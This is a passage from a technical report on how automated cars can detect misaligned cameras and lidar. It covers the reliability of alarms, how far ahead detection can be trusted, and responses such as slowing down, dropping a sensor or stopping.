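Unusual features should reveal known changes better than unknown ones. A new camera height gives the network an unfamiliar view, while a lidar turned by two degrees still records an ordinary-looking street. Beemelmanns and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They used the familiarity of the features to adjust the detector's estimate of its own position errors. The estimate became more realistic for the other five kinds of degraded lidar data but less realistic for misaligned data, where its error rose from 7.6 to 8.9 percent. The same signal did improve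 the confidence scores under misalignment, lowering their ECE from 11.0 to 9.3 percent, so the features carry some information about misalignment.

An alignment residual is the mismatch between projected lidar points and the image. It is the most direct signal of an unknown change, but it can't reveal a known one. The check by Tahiraj and colleagues caught nearly all the errors it was trained to find.

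It is easy to choose a bad threshold for alignment evidence. Ma and Yan tested whether a confidence measure could identify the good corrections their method proposed. With small and large misalignments pooled, the area under the curve was 0.75, which looked good enough, but it was 0.51 for the small misalignments alone and 0.65 for the large ones alone. The measure mostly reflected the size of the original misalignment. A carmaker could be misled in the same way if it tests its alarm on a mixture of very small and very large errors.

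An alignment estimate is more useful as a range than as a single value. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Extrinsic Calibration* (Cocheteux, Moreau and Davoine, 2025) describes a method that produces intervals containing the true alignment at a chosen rate. If a car can tolerate a pitch error of 0.2 degrees, an interval from 0.3 to 0.9 degrees justifies an alarm, while one from 0.1 to 0.9 calls for more data. The guarantee depends on new data resembling the data used to set the intervals, so they would need to be set separately for each vehicle design.

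Checking whether objects appear to move in physically plausible ways can reveal both kinds of change. If the camera from the recall example is tilted down by half a degree, a parked car 50 metres away appears to be 73 metres away. After the camera moves 10 metres forward, the parked car is 40 metres away but appears to be 53. It seems to have come 20 metres closer, as if it were driving towards the camera at about the camera's own speed. A network that overestimates distance by half after a known change produces a similar contradiction, because its estimate falls from 75 metres to 60 when the camera has moved only 10. The check fails if every distance is overestimated by the same amount, since the apparent movement is then correct. It also requires objects known to be stationary, or a radar that measures the objects' speed.

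Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than disagreement, because detectors can make the same mistake. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports road tests at 25 mph (40 km/h) in which a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. The car needed 19 metres to stop, and the models initially all failed to detect the sign.

| Signal | Known changes it can miss | Unknown changes it can miss |
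|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Any that leave scores high or cause missed objects | Most small misalignments, since objects still look normal |
| Unusual internal features | Harmful ones that produce familiar-looking features | Small turns that leave the scene looking ordinary |
| Alignment residuals | All of them, if the file is correct | Sensors that turn together, and some lens or lidar errors |
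| Plausibility and disagreement | Objects that every sensor or model misses | Constant offsets, and errors that all the sensors share |

No single signal in the table covers every case, so a car needs several of them. Alignment residuals and plausibility checks seem to be the best pair for detecting an unknown sensor change. If the change is known, testing with labelled data is better than any of the four signals.

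### How often is an alarm right?

The numbers in this example are invented. One drive in 1,000 has a misaligned sensor. A check catches 95 percent of misaligned sensors and wrongly flags 1 percent of aligned ones.

In 100,000 drives, 100 have a misaligned sensor, and the check flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are therefore correct, even though the check catches 95 percent of the drives with a misaligned sensor and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest.

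Requiring three alarms in a row greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. The chance of three false alarms is 0.01³, or one in a million, while the chance of three correct alarms is 0.95³, or 86 percent. The combined alarm is then right about 99.9 percent of the time, but the car misses 14 misaligned sensors in 100 instead of 5.

Errors in successive frames are correlated. If an unusual bridge causes an error in the check in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. The table shows what happens when one false alarm makes the next 50 percent likely, and when an error lasts for the whole drive.

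| Rule | Misaligned drives flagged (of 100) | Aligned drives flagged (of 99,900) | Alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Three in a row, independent errors | 86 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Three in a row, a false alarm repeats half the time | At least 86 | 250 | About 26% |
| Three in a row, errors last the whole drive | 95 | 999 | 9% |

TRIM's results also suggest that nearby frames add little information. Using four frames raised the area under the curve from 0.686 to 0.704. If the frames were independent readings of the same condition, and the scores were normally distributed, it should have risen to roughly 0.83. This isn't a clean test of independence, because a miss can come and go between frames, but it is a reason not to multiply the frames' error rates together. Ma and Yan treat whole drives as their statistical unit for this reason.

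The 99.9 percent figure also applies to only one set of three checks. A car that checks once a second makes 3,600 checks in an hour. Even if errors are independent, about 355 of the 99,900 aligned cars would get three false alarms in a row at some point in that hour. Nearly all of the 100 misaligned cars would also get three alarms in a row, so about 22 percent of the cars that did would be misaligned.

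Counting alarms over a longer period works better for a misalignment that persists. Over 60 checks, a misaligned car would average 57 alarms and an aligned car 0.6, so a threshold of 30 would separate them easily if the errors were independent. Spreading the checks over different streets makes the errors more independent but takes time. With one check a second, three checks take up to three seconds after the fault, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. Sixty checks take up to a minute, in which the car travels 1.7 kilometres, and that is too far to drive after a sudden knock to a sensor.

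### Before release, at start-up and on the road

Engineers should handle a known sensor change almost entirely before release, while they have labeled data, time and the new vehicle. They can then measure accuracy directly, refit the confidence scores and set the thresholds. Measuring how far the new sensor layout is from the original can help them decide the order of the tests.

A false alarm at start-up does little harm because the driver can drive without the function, so the car can use a more sensitive threshold. It can check for a fault stored on an earlier trip or a repair that wasn't followed by calibration, and compare its camera data with its lidar data. A plausibility check that relies on the car's own movement has to wait until the car drives off.

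A car's repair history also affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that one in ten cars with a replaced windscreen has a misaligned camera. With the same check as before, a single alarm on one of these cars is right 91 percent of the time. If the workshop records the replacement in the car's computer, an alarm becomes more useful even though the check is the same.

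On the road, the checks must catch changes that happened after start-up, and a wrong reaction can be dangerous. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that monitors must cover the sensor data, the model and its outputs, and that different alerts may call for different actions. It also recommends checking accumulated data for slow shifts. Averaging alignment estimates over many trips could reveal a drift too small to trigger an alarm in any single frame.

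### How far away detection is reliable

To choose a response, the car needs to know how far ahead it can still rely on its sensors. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, define this as the greatest distance x at which a detection is good enough often enough:

distance = max { x : P(y > y₀) > p₀ }

Here y is the confidence score multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The engineer chooses the required quality y₀ and the required probability p₀. Jiang and colleagues suggest values of 0.1 to 0.3 for pedestrian emergency braking, where missing someone is the worst outcome, and 0.6 to 0.9 for high-speed lane keeping, where a false detection can disturb the steering. So one car may need several thresholds for the same detector.

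*Perception Characteristics Distance* uses data from drives towards a parked car on a test track and averages the distance over many threshold settings. The table gives its results for two detectors, taken from the paper's full tables. The speeds were calculated for this report and show how fast a car could go and still stop within that distance, assuming half a second of reaction time followed by braking at 5 m/s².

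| Conditions | Grounding DINO | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 93 m, 101 km/h | 105 m, 108 km/h |
| Rainy daylight | 87 m, 97 km/h | 57 m, 78 km/h |
| Rainy night | 30 m, 54 km/h | 4 m, 15 km/h |

The detector with the longer range in clear daylight was almost useless on a rainy night, so a single speed limit for bad weather would not suit both detectors. Neither had any extra training for this track, and a production system should do better. A carmaker could compare camera layouts by repeating the test with each one.

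This measure would not reveal a tilted camera, however, because it compares boxes within the image, and the predicted box still fits the car there when the software has the distance wrong. The carmaker also has to measure the distances before release, because a car on the road has no true boxes for comparison.

### Matching the response to the error and the time

If a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance d, the time left before the car must brake is

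t = (d − v² / 2a) / v

where v is the speed and a the braking rate. With d = 90 metres and a = 5 m/s², the car has about 0.5 seconds at 100 km/h, 1.8 seconds at 80 km/h and 3.7 seconds at 60 km/h. Only at 60 km/h is there time for three checks, one second apart, before it has to brake. Slowing down therefore makes room for a more reliable decision.

How much the car must slow down depends on the size of the error. With the camera tilted down by half a degree, an obstacle that appears 90 metres away is really 58 metres away, and a car that reacts at that moment can stop in time from 78 km/h. But the car must still react when the obstacle appears 90 metres away. If its planner calculates that 58 metres is enough at the lower speed and waits until the obstacle appears that close, the true distance will be only 43 metres.

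The planner therefore needs extra distance as well as a lower speed. *VLM-CASE* (2026) gives a formula for the gap to the vehicle ahead that adds a margin when visibility is poor. The full margin grows with speed. A moderate loss of visibility adds little of it, while a severe loss adds almost all of it. A carmaker could add distance in the same way when the alignment is uncertain.

In a simulation, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the same probability of a perception failure did more harm on open stretches than at intersections when vehicles drove fast, and the reverse when they drove slowly.

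How sure the car has to be depends on the cost of being wrong. If P is the probability that an alarm is right, reacting makes sense when

P × cost of ignoring a real fault > (1 − P) × cost of reacting needlessly

If an alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, responding is justified when ignoring a real fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding needlessly. That is probably true of slowing down slightly and leaving a larger gap, but it may well be false of stopping in a motorway lane. A single alarm can therefore justify slowing down without justifying a stop.

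| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start the function | A fault is suspected before driving | A false alarm removes a working function |
| Reduce speed and increase the gap | The error is small or the evidence weak | Other traffic may be much faster |
| Drop the affected sensor | The car knows which sensor is wrong and its model works without it | The remaining sensors form a new setup |
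| Ask the driver to take over | Sensing is good enough until the driver responds | The driver may respond late or not at all |
| Stop | Sensing is inadequate, or nobody takes over | The stopped car becomes a hazard |

These responses can overlap. A car can slow down immediately, run more checks, and then ask the driver to take over if the alarm persists. If an obstacle is already close, the car has to brake without waiting for the checks or the driver. The law may also set how long the car has to wait for the driver to take over.

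### Dropping a sensor

When a car stops using a sensor, its software can identify which one is missing, but the model may never have trained without it. Losing a camera also removes the overlap between its view and those of neighbouring cameras.

How well a model works without one of its sensors depends on its design and training. Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues tested five models that combine cameras and lidar, and found that the most robust, CMT, had been trained with one type of sensor missing at random. CMT's design also differs from the others, so training may not explain its whole advantage. Another model, TransFusion, starts its search for objects from lidar points alone, and it performed much worse when the lidar data were degraded. Carmakers should therefore test the model with each reduced set of sensors before release and let the car fall back only on sets that pass.

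Dropping a sensor also weakens monitoring. A car that stops using its only lidar can no longer check the cameras against it, and thresholds set for the full sensor setup may no longer be right. If a camera and a lidar disagree and nothing shows which one has moved, the car may drop the good one. It is safer to slow down and use the more cautious of the two distance estimates until a third source shows which sensor has moved.

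### The risk of stopping

Stopping removes the danger of hitting something ahead, but it endangers traffic behind. In the invented example, a car that stopped after every alarm would make 999 needless stops and 95 justified ones. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping without analysing the surroundings doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

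Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such stops. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several automated cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2026, a stopped car in the same city obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting. The reports show that stopping can do harm, but not how often, because the collection leaves out the stops that prevented a crash.

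In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. False alarms could cause a similar blockage if a software update or unusual weather affected every car at once. An operator that chose a threshold by assuming that cars' errors were independent would expect such an event almost never to happen.

Stopping the car also does not fix the fault. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimum-risk manoeuvre, including sensor faults, and find that existing rules barely cover what should happen next. EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave its stopping place only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If a camera is misaligned, someone therefore has to tow the car or, if its remaining sensors are good enough, let it "limp" at restricted speed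 to a safer place. Kröger and Brettin conclude that, at least in the early years, this decision will need help from a person outside the car, who may have to rely on data from the same faulty sensors.
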